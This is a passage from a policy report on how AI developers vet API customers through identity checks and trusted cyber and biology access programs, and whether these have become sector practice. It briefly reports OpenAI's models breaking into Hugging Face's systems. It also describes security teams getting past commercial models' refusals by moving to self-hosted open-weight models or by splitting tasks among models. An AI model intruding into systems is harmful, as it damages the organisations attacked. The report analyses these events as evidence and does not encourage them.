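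The files contained code that runs in a user's browser, not customers' documents. Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), explained in *Post-incident review* that the site had exposed source maps, files that turn compressed browser code back into a form engineers can easily read. An engineer had created the site on 4 February, and Persona took it down on 16 February, 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post. Harris wrote that the site held no customer data or passwords, but admitted that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test sites and no automatic way to detect them.

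In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that the 269 checks were options and that a client would not necessarily need them all. The exposed code therefore doesn't show which checks OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its customers, so API customers have to rely on what the AI developer discloses.

Accounts of how long Persona keeps data also differ. Malwarebytes reported that Persona could keep some information for up to three years. According to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn ID verification partner Persona under fire for security concerns*, Song said Persona deleted biometric data immediately after processing and other personal data within 30 days. Both accounts may be true, because Persona says its clients control deletion and Song was responding to a complaint about LinkedIn's checks. Neither account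 necessarily applies to someone who verifies for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Leaks at other companies show why people worry. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of about 70,000 users of the messaging platform Discord through a customer-service contractor, not Persona. In September 2026, *Identity Verification Is Broken* (Torpey, 2026) reported that a criminal service was offering more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licenses. The scans allegedly came from an identity-verification company, and the FBI was investigating the source.

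The Discord leak also shows a risk of the human review that customers want. The stolen images came from users who had appealed decisions about their age, according to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*. Customers who offer to email their passports to OpenAI's support staff are asking for a similar process. If OpenAI agreed, it could correct more mistakes, but more people and systems would hold copies of the documents. A safer appeal process would let the reviewer see the document inside the verification system, as Anthropic's staff can.

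OpenAI has also had a vendor leak, though apparently a less serious one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) described a suit over a November 2025 breach at Mixpanel. The complaint listed names, email addresses, locations and technical details as exposed, but not government IDs or selfies.

### The reaction to Anthropic's checks

Anthropic chose Persona two months after the source-map incident, and its April 2026 announcement drew similar complaints. Biometric Update described unhappy users, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reported that some users feared the company would store their data or use it for other purposes. Anthropic denied this and said the check typically took less than five minutes.

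The complaints returned in June, when Anthropic announced its July privacy policy. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quoted a Reddit thread's AI-generated summary, which described the community as overwhelmingly opposed. Some users objected to Persona's connection with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, which had invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer had said Thiel had no role in running the company.

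A Reddit thread attracts people who care strongly about the subject, so it is poor evidence of what most customers think. Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported how many people refused the check or canceled a subscription because of it. It went ahead with the policy despite the protests, and by August its help page listed broader grounds for asking users to verify. The protests may still have encouraged Anthropic to keep the checks selective.

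### What checks cost the developer

The best evidence that friction influenced a developer's decision is an undated case study that Persona published about OpenAI. It is marketing material, but it quotes Jake Brill, who led product for OpenAI's abuse prevention team. Brill said OpenAI wanted its products to reach as many people as possible, which would be extremely difficult if signing up were hard. According to Persona, asking everyone for a government ID "seemed excessive".

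OpenAI chose sanctions screening instead, which automatically checks the user's name against lists of people and organizations that governments have banned companies from serving. Persona ran the searches and changed its matching rules for OpenAI, which reduced matches by more than 40%. Each search took 18 milliseconds, while OpenAI had asked for 100 because people may give up if sign-up takes too long.

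Persona reported that more than 99% of screenings were automatic. If 1% of a million new users needed further attention, that would still be 10,000 cases. Getting fewer matches from looser rules helps only if the matches removed were false alarms, and Persona didn't say whether those rules also missed any sanctioned users.

Brill mentioned that OpenAI might later check developers and businesses, so the company had considered organization verification before introducing it, and competing priorities may have delayed it. But his comments about easy sign-up concerned all users of OpenAI's services, including people who only wanted to chat. A company can easily accept more friction for the much smaller group that wants its newest models through the API.

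Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many customers abandon an ID check, or what reviews and appeals cost. Wybitul estimates that each ID check costs less than $2, which suggests that the vendor's fee isn't the main obstacle. At that price, 100,000 checks would cost less than $200,000, and losing one large API customer could cost more. A difficult appeal could also take hours of staff time.

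OpenAI avoided some support costs by leaving customers to do part of the work themselves. Persona told users who contacted it to ask OpenAI, and several complained that OpenAI sent automated or standard replies. A customer in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* said that he had sent incorporation papers and IDs several times without getting a useful answer. Poor support delayed him by months. Staff later found that his organization had been approved on 11 August 2025.

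Checks can also conflict with a customer's duty of confidentiality. A security firm whose clients forbid data retention may be willing to show its registration papers but still be unable to join Anthropic's cyber program.

### Did customers switch?

Several customers threatened to leave OpenAI. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* describes a customer who passed Persona's check on 8 August 2025, but whom OpenAI refused access without giving a reason. He wrote that he was being forced to use competitors to keep his projects going. A solo developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* said he would make sure he had alternatives, even if this took time and money. These posts show that customers intended to switch, but not how much business OpenAI lost.

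The clearest case of a company actually switching models came in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The company needed to analyze large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers.

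Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not named the model it tried first. Nine days later, Fortune (2026) identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

Classifiers caused this switch, not an ID check. Approval might have helped with Opus, but Anthropic's cyber program did not cover Fable in July. The program also aimed to answer applications within two business days, while Hugging Face was trying to finish its analysis in hours. A security team therefore needs approval before an attack. Hugging Face also found that by running the open model itself, it kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials off other companies' servers. Some teams might therefore prefer an open model even with approval.

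*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing a second team's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. As with the first team, the friction came from model refusals rather than identity checks.

Discord offers a closer comparison for ID checks. Biometric Update reported an exodus of users to TeamSpeak and Stoat after Discord announced its age checks. But Discord had recently lost control of thousands of users' IDs, and people can move a group chat to another free service fairly easily, whereas a company that builds on an AI model may have to rewrite and retest its product. The comparison makes switching plausible but is weak evidence of how many API customers would leave.

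Customers can also split their work among several models. Escape, a security company approved by both OpenAI and Anthropic, sends different parts of its testing to different commercial and open-weight models. If one model refuses a task, Escape can give it to another. A developer could therefore lose some of a customer's business even if the customer keeps its account.

### When vetting makes access easier

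An access program removes friction for experts whose requests the filters already block. In May 2026, the newsletter AppSec Santa described how Claude Code refused to help its writer analyze malware that searched computers for the login tokens of AI programming tools, including Claude Code. The refusal linked to the application form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

He applied at noon as a one-person research practice, citing his published work on the malware. Anthropic approved him at 3:27 that afternoon. He then repeated his question and got the technical explanation he wanted.

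This is one successful applicant's account, and he reconstructed the original question from memory. Someone without a public record might have waited longer or been refused. Still, his account shows that vetting doesn't have to take weeks, and that a developer can reduce confusion by telling blocked users where to apply.

Companies advertise their admission to trusted access programs, which suggests they think it impresses customers. AppSec Santa counted announcements by Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND between 11 and 20 May. Escape announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's program and Anthropic's. Reclaim Security said in its announcement that the standard safeguards can interrupt defensive research. These companies have an interest in presenting approval as valuable, and rejected applicants are unlikely to publicize their rejection.

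The contrast with the complaints on OpenAI's forum fits Wybitul's distinction between unlocking blocked answers and adding a check where there was none. A malware analyst can find a five-minute passport check useful because it unlocks answers, while someone building an image editor can see the same check as a pointless new obstacle.

### Did friction or risk determine the timing?

The access programs followed the developers' judgments about risk, which suggests that friction was not the main cause of delay. Anthropic described its biology exemptions in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. OpenAI started its biology program in the year it first treated a model as High in biology, and its cyber pilot in February 2026 with the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If friction had been the main cause, the programs should have appeared when checks became cheaper or customers became more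 willing to accept them.

Anthropic's cyber program fits the same pattern. Runtime's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities* reported that Anthropic invited security professionals to apply to the program when it released Opus 4.7, the first model on which it automatically blocked high-risk cyber requests. The connection is partly practical, because a developer has nothing to unlock for approved customers until it blocks some kind of help.

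Developers set these thresholds themselves and decide when a model has reached them. A company worried about losing customers could set a high threshold or interpret test results leniently, so business concerns may have indirectly influenced the timing. There is some evidence against this. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 required it, and OpenAI began planning for High cyber capability before it had a model that it treated as High.

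Risk thresholds explain the general ID checks less well. OpenAI introduced organization verification three months before it first treated a model as High in biology, and said it did so because a small minority of developers were misusing its API. Such misuse had existed earlier, and Persona's case study makes friction a more plausible cause of delay here, although OpenAI may also have become more worried about distillation in early 2025.

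The thresholds also can't explain why biology access stayed limited after developers had crossed them. OpenAI's broader application form was online by June 2026, almost a year after ChatGPT agent launched. Anthropic's life-science program was still invite-only in September 2026, more than fifteen months after ASL-3 took effect. Either a shortage of qualified reviewers or fear of approving the wrong person could have caused the delay. But Anthropic opened its cyber program to applications as soon as it introduced the blocks on Opus 4.7, even though those applications also needed review. This suggests that caution about biology mattered more than the general cost of vetting customers.

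## Have the measures spread far enough to count as sector practice?

A measure is sector practice when it is so common and settled among comparable developers that people can fairly ask a developer that omits it to explain why. By December 2026, vetted access to cybersecurity help came closest to this standard, and ID checks on ordinary API customers fell well short.

British safety regulators use a similar idea, "relevant good practice", which means the methods of controlling a given kind of hazard that they accept as satisfying the law. A company that uses a different method has to show that it controls the risk at least as well.

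Customer checks at AI developers are too new for a regulator to have settled the matter in this way, so the judgment depends on four questions:

- How many comparable developers have the measure?
- Are their versions similar enough to state a minimum?
- Do outside bodies recognize it, and do they require it or only mention it?
- Does it survive when a rival could win customers by dropping it?

The comparable developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, which all sell access to their own general-purpose models. Microsoft and Amazon are relevant mainly as sellers of other companies' models, and they use the registration forms described earlier. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their leading models, so people could download those models without passing a check on API customers.

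### How Google came to restrict its cyber models

Google started later than OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2025, it announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model meant to help security professionals, according to BetaNews' *Google launches Sec-Gemini v1 AI model to improve cybersecurity defense* (2025). An experimental model is weak evidence that Google has a standing program with entry conditions.

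A year later, Google still preferred general-purpose models for security work, as the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* indicates. By then, Anthropic had given Google vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview as part of a small group, and Google's cloud business was offering the model to selected customers in a private preview.

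Google changed course within months. On 21 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built to find and patch software flaws. Citing the technology's dual-use nature, it said it would limit access to governments and trusted partners through a pilot. On 2 September, Google introduced a named scheme for this restricted access, the Fairwind Program, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

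In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote that governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software millions of people depend on would get access first. He put the number of participating partners at more than 650. Since he gave this figure on the day of the launch, it presumably includes organizations that Google was already working with.

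The conditions resemble those of the upper tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. Approved organizations must identify each user individually and use sign-in methods that resist phishing. They may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and they must track who uses it. They can't share or resell access. Permitted dual-use work includes authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis.

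Organizations apply for Google's more capable cyber model through their Google Cloud account team, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, both let individuals apply for their lowest tiers. Independent researchers can still use CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws, because Google offers it with its publicly available models to any cloud customer without vetting.

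### Two weeks' head start, then a permanent list

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, in two ways. It gave trusted defenders access first and made paying API customers wait temporarily, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). It also planned to give a version without cyber guardrails only to those defenders and its own staff.

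Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that Argon became generally available on 13 October, less than two weeks after Google announced it. The version for cyber work also became generally available that day, but only to customers on the Fairwind allowlist, a list of approved cloud projects.

Google kept the allowlist for its next models and seems to have dropped the head start:

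| Model | Ordinary version generally available | Cyber version available to the Fairwind allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |

Approved defenders had to wait five days longer than everyone else for the cyber version of Neon. They may have had earlier private access to Carbon or Neon, which release notes wouldn't show because they record finished products. Still, Google used the allowlist for all three of these models, which makes it look like a settled rule, whereas a head start given once looks more like caution about one launch.

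Google makes the same distinction in its contracts. It classifies Neon as a "Google Frontier Model" and its cyber version as a "Google Frontier Cyber Model", and a different section of the service terms governs each.

### What Google asks of everyone else

The clearest evidence for ordinary customers concerns monitoring. When Google's systems flag a prompt sent to one of its less advanced models, authorized employees may read it and ask the customer for an explanation, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers who don't resolve the problem can lose the service. Large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from the prompt logging this requires. Google has a separate process for its frontier models.

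On 11 November, Google also introduced safety identifiers that work like OpenAI's for several kinds of Gemini and Veo requests. Google Cloud recommends them for resellers and applications with many customers.

Neither measure reveals a customer's legal name to Google. A billing account may do so in practice, but it is unclear whether Google ever asks API customers for a passport.

There is also no clear evidence either way on whether Google has a route for qualified scientists to get biology safeguards lifted. Google said it was strengthening Argon's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before the broad release, but this concerns only what the model blocks. Marshall and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more restricted biology questions in July 2026 than in May, so some virologists probably have a use for such a route.

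An allowlist can be a stage in a product's launch, so counting every allowlist as a safety measure would overstate how far vetting has spread. Until 17 November, Google's cloud customers had to request access to AlphaGenome, a specialized biology model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Now any cloud project can use it. This doesn't mean that Google has relaxed its rules on dangerous pathogens, because AlphaGenome is a narrow scientific tool and doesn't answer a novice's questions about growing a virus.

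### Meta, xAI and Mistral

It is unclear whether Meta, xAI and Mistral verify their API customers. They may do so without saying so publicly, since developers don't always advertise their checks. OpenAI occasionally asked customers for ID before it had a public verification program. A company may also vet a few sensitive customers by private contract.

Meta built its reputation in AI partly on Llama, whose weights anyone who accepted the license could download. It now also sells its Muse models as a service. On 9 November 2026, Google Cloud began offering three of them, Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3, as previews. Google Cloud's entry for them doesn't mention an allowlist, although its entries for Google's own cyber models do. This evidence covers only one sales channel, and it doesn't show what Meta requires of direct customers or how strictly the models refuse dangerous requests.

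The same applies to xAI's Grok 4.7, which Google Cloud moved from preview to general availability on 27 October. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI raised the possibility of offering a model's full functionality only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies, which is close to the idea behind Daybreak Red or Fairwind. But the framework only describes something xAI could do, so it doesn't count as a program with an application form.

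Mistral, a French developer, sells an API and publishes the weights of many of its models. An ID check for those models could cover only customers who use Mistral's API, because anyone else can download the weights. Vetting therefore matters mostly for models whose weights Mistral doesn't publish.

### The measures at the end of 2025 and a year later

The tables below count only programs that were open to customers. "Not yet" means that the developer started later. "Not established" means that it is unclear whether the developer has the measure. Organization verification means a check on the company itself. OpenAI's 2025 procedure checked only one person's ID, so it counts as identity proofing despite its name.

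At the end of 2025:

| Developer | Identity proofing for API use | Organization verification | Vetted biology access | Vetted cyber access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required for some models and features since April 2025 | Not established | Select institutions, 2025 | Not yet, announced in December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Not yet | Only for organizations seeking exemptions, May 2025 | Case-by-case exemptions, May 2025 | Not yet |
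| Google | Not established | Not established | Not established | Experimental security model, April 2025, entry conditions not established |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

In December 2026, with the date of the latest description:

| Developer | Identity proofing for API use | Organization verification | Vetted biology access | Vetted cyber access |
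|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required for some products (November) | Required for some products (November) | By application, organizations only (September) | By application, individuals and organizations (November) |
| Anthropic | Occasional (August), required for the cyber program (December) | Possible (August), required for organizations in the cyber program (December) | Invite-only (September) | By application, individuals and organizations (December) |
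| Google | Not established | Background checks for Fairwind (page undated) | Not established | By application, organizations only (November) |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Vetted cyber access has changed the most. No developer had clearly opened such a program by the end of 2025. OpenAI started its pilot on 5 February 2026, Anthropic followed in April, and Google had a named program by 2 September.

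R&D World (2026) dates the industry's change to April, when Anthropic limited Mythos to approved partners and OpenAI began requiring a review for access to GPT-Rosalind. It links the shift to the models' capabilities. In the first month of Project Glasswing, roughly 50 partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. This fits the earlier finding that developers' judgments about risk, more than the cost of checking customers, decided when the programs appeared.

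Vetted biology access started earlier but spread less. OpenAI and Anthropic already offered it in 2025, and a year later they were still the only developers clearly known to do so.

### Is there a common minimum?

A count can mislead if companies use one name for different things. For cyber access, though, the three programs overlap enough to write down what they share. For organizations that want the most permissive help, each developer:

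- investigates the organization before approving it;
- demands stronger account security than a password;
- limits use to defensive or authorized work;
- restricts resale, or requires separate permission to serve other companies.

Fairwind, OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access have all of these, but the details differ. Anthropic publishes the kinds of evidence it accepts. Google describes what its background check covers but not what an applicant has to show. Anthropic also caps the number of users, while Google asks organizations to track theirs.

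This minimum describes what the three developers promise to do, and their staff may not apply the rules equally strictly. A background check could take a week at one company and ten minutes at another. None of the three publishes a refusal rate or the results of an outside audit of its vetting.

There is no such minimum for individuals, because Google has no evident route for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic carry out ordinary identity proofing in almost the same way, partly because both hired Persona. They differ on when to require it. OpenAI requires it for particular products, so customers can find out in advance that they will face it. Anthropic mostly reserves it for selected cases. A minimum standard for the procedure would be easy to write, but a rule about who has to go through it would match only one company's practice.

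Providers' checks on organizations have less in common. OpenAI and Anthropic collect a company's legal name and address and can look the company up in a registry. Google's background check covers conduct, which a registry doesn't record. A new company with honest owners might pass the registry check but have no security history for Google to examine.

Biology is the hardest area to summarize because OpenAI publishes detailed terms, Anthropic only outlines its vetting, and neither says exactly which questions its models will answer only for approved users. Until developers adopt a shared boundary like the one Marshall and colleagues proposed, "vetted biology access" could mean quite different permissions at each company.

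### What the industry's own forum called common

The most direct outside evidence on biology is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (30 July 2025), which lists ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. The forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it was in a good position to know what developers were doing.

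The forum marked each safeguard according to how established it was:

| Safeguard | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training models to refuse, automated monitoring of requests and answers | In every member's safety framework, apart from some newer training methods |
| Staged deployment, blocking sanctioned countries | In the frameworks of one or several members, but not all |
| Verifying users' real-world identity before granting certain capabilities | Experimental or proposed |
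| Opening certain capabilities only to authenticated users in a suitable context | Experimental or proposed |

By this list, neither ID checks nor vetted biology access was sector practice in mid-2025. The forum named only refusal training and automated monitoring as commonly used practices.

The label "experimental" is defensible, even though OpenAI had been checking IDs for three months and Anthropic had announced its exemptions in May. OpenAI's check wasn't designed to unlock biology help, and Anthropic was granting exemptions by hand to organizations it already knew. The forum's other two labels also record what members wrote in their frameworks. A framework can lag behind what a company does, or it might promise something the company has not built.

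The Frontier Model Forum described access control in general as widely used. Access control also includes blocking entire countries, so this description doesn't conflict with the Forum's view of identity checks or show that such checks are normal.

The forum described its list as a non-prescriptive overview and included drawbacks of ID checks, such as that they may shut out people with legitimate reasons to remain anonymous. A developer that decided against ID checks in 2025 could have cited its own industry's document in support. That argument is weaker now that two programs have operated for more than a year, but it still has some force because nobody has measured how well the programs work.

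In the comparable case of gene synthesis, the forum recommends that companies selling DNA screen both their orders and their customers, but notes that some don't because the law doesn't require it. Customer checks can leave gaps for years even when they are well understood and widely praised.

### Codes, guidance and the US order

Governments have mentioned vetted access more often than they have required it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter obliges signatories to adopt appropriate safeguards against systemic risks, and gives one example of staging access to a model, which is to limit API access to vetted users.

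The code requires signatories to have appropriate safeguards and gives vetting as one example. A signatory could argue that training its model to refuse and filtering requests were enough, without checking anyone's identity. The example still matters, because a developer whose other safeguards failed could hardly claim that nobody had thought of vetting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign.

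The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance in 2024 on managing the misuse of dual-use models. The voluntary guidance treats limits on access as one of several tools for keeping risk at an acceptable level. The Frontier Model Forum cites it in a passage about weighing safety against cost, performance and privacy. A developer could follow such guidance carefully and still decide that its existing safeguards were enough.

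A US presidential order of 2 June 2026 comes closer to the subject. R&D World reports that under the order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before they release them to "other trusted partners". Whether a model is covered depends on its cyber capabilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. Participation is voluntary, and Help Net Security reports that Google is taking part.

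The order's wording implicitly recognizes that developers release some models to trusted partners before releasing them to the public. But the order covers what the government sees and when, and sets no standard for choosing the partners. A developer could comply fully and then sell the model to any paying customer without checking who they are.

None of these documents requires model developers to adopt identity proofing, organization verification or vetted access. But vetted access now appears in official texts from both the EU and the US, which makes it harder to call the idea eccentric.

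### Does vetting survive competition?

In 2026, security professionals were complaining about refusals and application forms. Google could have sold them a permissive cyber model without either, but it built a restricted program instead. Flynn advertised 3.8 Flash Cyber as cheaper to run than larger frontier models and did not promise easier approval.

This is the best sign that vetted cyber access can withstand competition, though only a modest one. Restricting a cyber model may lose few sales, because the customers with the most money, governments and large companies, can pass the checks. Announcements by newly admitted security companies suggest that approval also has some marketing value. Vetting would face a harder test if a rival began winning those customers with a comparable model that required none.

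Developers are also under pressure to approve more people, faster. Within six months, Anthropic went from choosing its partners to accepting applications from individuals. Each expansion like this admits defenders who had been left out, but it can also weaken the vetting. Counting programs would miss that change because the program keeps its name.

More frequent releases also make a long review harder to accommodate. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A full 30-day government review would take up about three-fifths of the 49-day gap, before any trusted partner had started work. Each model would reach the market later, and a competitor that skipped the voluntary process could release first. Releases need not become less frequent, because a laboratory can prepare its next model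 during the review.

The short gap between releases also helps in judging whether a practice is settled, because ten months at that pace covers about six releases by a single laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had several chances to drop vetting for a new cyber model, and none has done so.

Open-weight models are the more persistent competitor, because anyone who has the file can use them without vetting. These models are also cheap to use through an API. In June, DeepSeek charged about $0.44 for a million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and $0.87 for a million output tokens. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, roughly 11 and 34 times as much. A customer who already finds the vetting tedious has a financial reason to check whether the cheaper model is good enough.

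### A verdict on each measure

Identity proofing for ordinary API use is not sector practice. One developer is known to require it for particular products, and another uses it occasionally. Outside bodies mention it mainly as an option, and the two companies disagree about when it is necessary. A developer can omit identity proofing without departing from an accepted norm, but it should still explain how it keeps banned users from returning.

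Whether organization verification counts as sector practice depends on the kind of access a customer wants. It is no more established than the ID check as a condition for buying ordinary API access. However, all three developers that offer companies less restricted cyber help require it. A developer that unlocked exploit development for a company without confirming that the company existed would clearly depart from their practice.

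Vetted biology access is an emerging practice. Two leading developers have kept it for more than a year and expanded it, so it is more than a trial. But the content of their programs is too vague to define a minimum standard, and it isn't established that any other developer has done the same. The wide range of refusal rates that Marshall and colleagues measured suggests that developers don't yet agree on what to restrict.

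Vetted cyber access counts as sector practice, but only among developers that offer a model with reduced cyber safeguards. All three known cases follow it, their main requirements overlap, and it has lasted through several releases. If a fourth developer sold a comparable model without vetting, its customers, competitors and regulators could reasonably ask why.

The condition matters because it excludes two kinds of developer from the count. The first keeps strict safeguards for everyone and offers no permissive version. Its lack of vetting burdens security professionals but does not help attackers. The second never restricts cyber requests, so it has no restrictions to lift for vetted users. This developer is more worrying because it lacks the safeguards themselves, and a norm about vetting would not apply to it.

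The evidence also leaves out Meta, xAI and Mistral, half of the six developers. If all three have similar programs, the condition would hardly be necessary. But if one of them sells an equally capable and permissive model to anyone, the practice would look much more like an agreement among the other three companies.

### Counting by use instead of by company

Counting companies gives Mistral the same weight as OpenAI, although their market shares may be very different. Weighting companies by use could change the verdicts, but the result would depend on what is counted as use.

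Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together handled 80% of the world's API requests, and that customers approved for cyber work sent 1% of those. The companies offering vetted cyber access would then account for 80% of use, which looks much better than three companies out of six. But only 0.8% of all requests would come from approved customers, which makes the measure look negligible.

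Neither figure is enough to tell whether these measures are sector practice. Most people never ask for an exploit, so even a well-aimed program should affect only a small share of all requests. A more useful figure would be the share of sensitive requests that go to developers that block them for unvetted users and allow them for vetted customers, but no developer appears to publish it.

Measuring ordinary identity proofing by use would probably make it appear more widespread, but not enough to change the conclusion. OpenAI is large enough that a large share of API customers may be familiar with its check. But in 2025 OpenAI exempted many of its biggest spenders from parts of the check, and they account for a disproportionate share of requests. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft have faced Microsoft's registration rules instead.

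Vetted cyber access could look less widespread when measured by share of activity than by number of companies. When Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, model developers could no longer count its requests, and they couldn't count those of an attacker who did the same. If a large part of sensitive cyber work now happens this way, vetting is normal among the leading sellers but covers only a minority of the activity it is meant to control.
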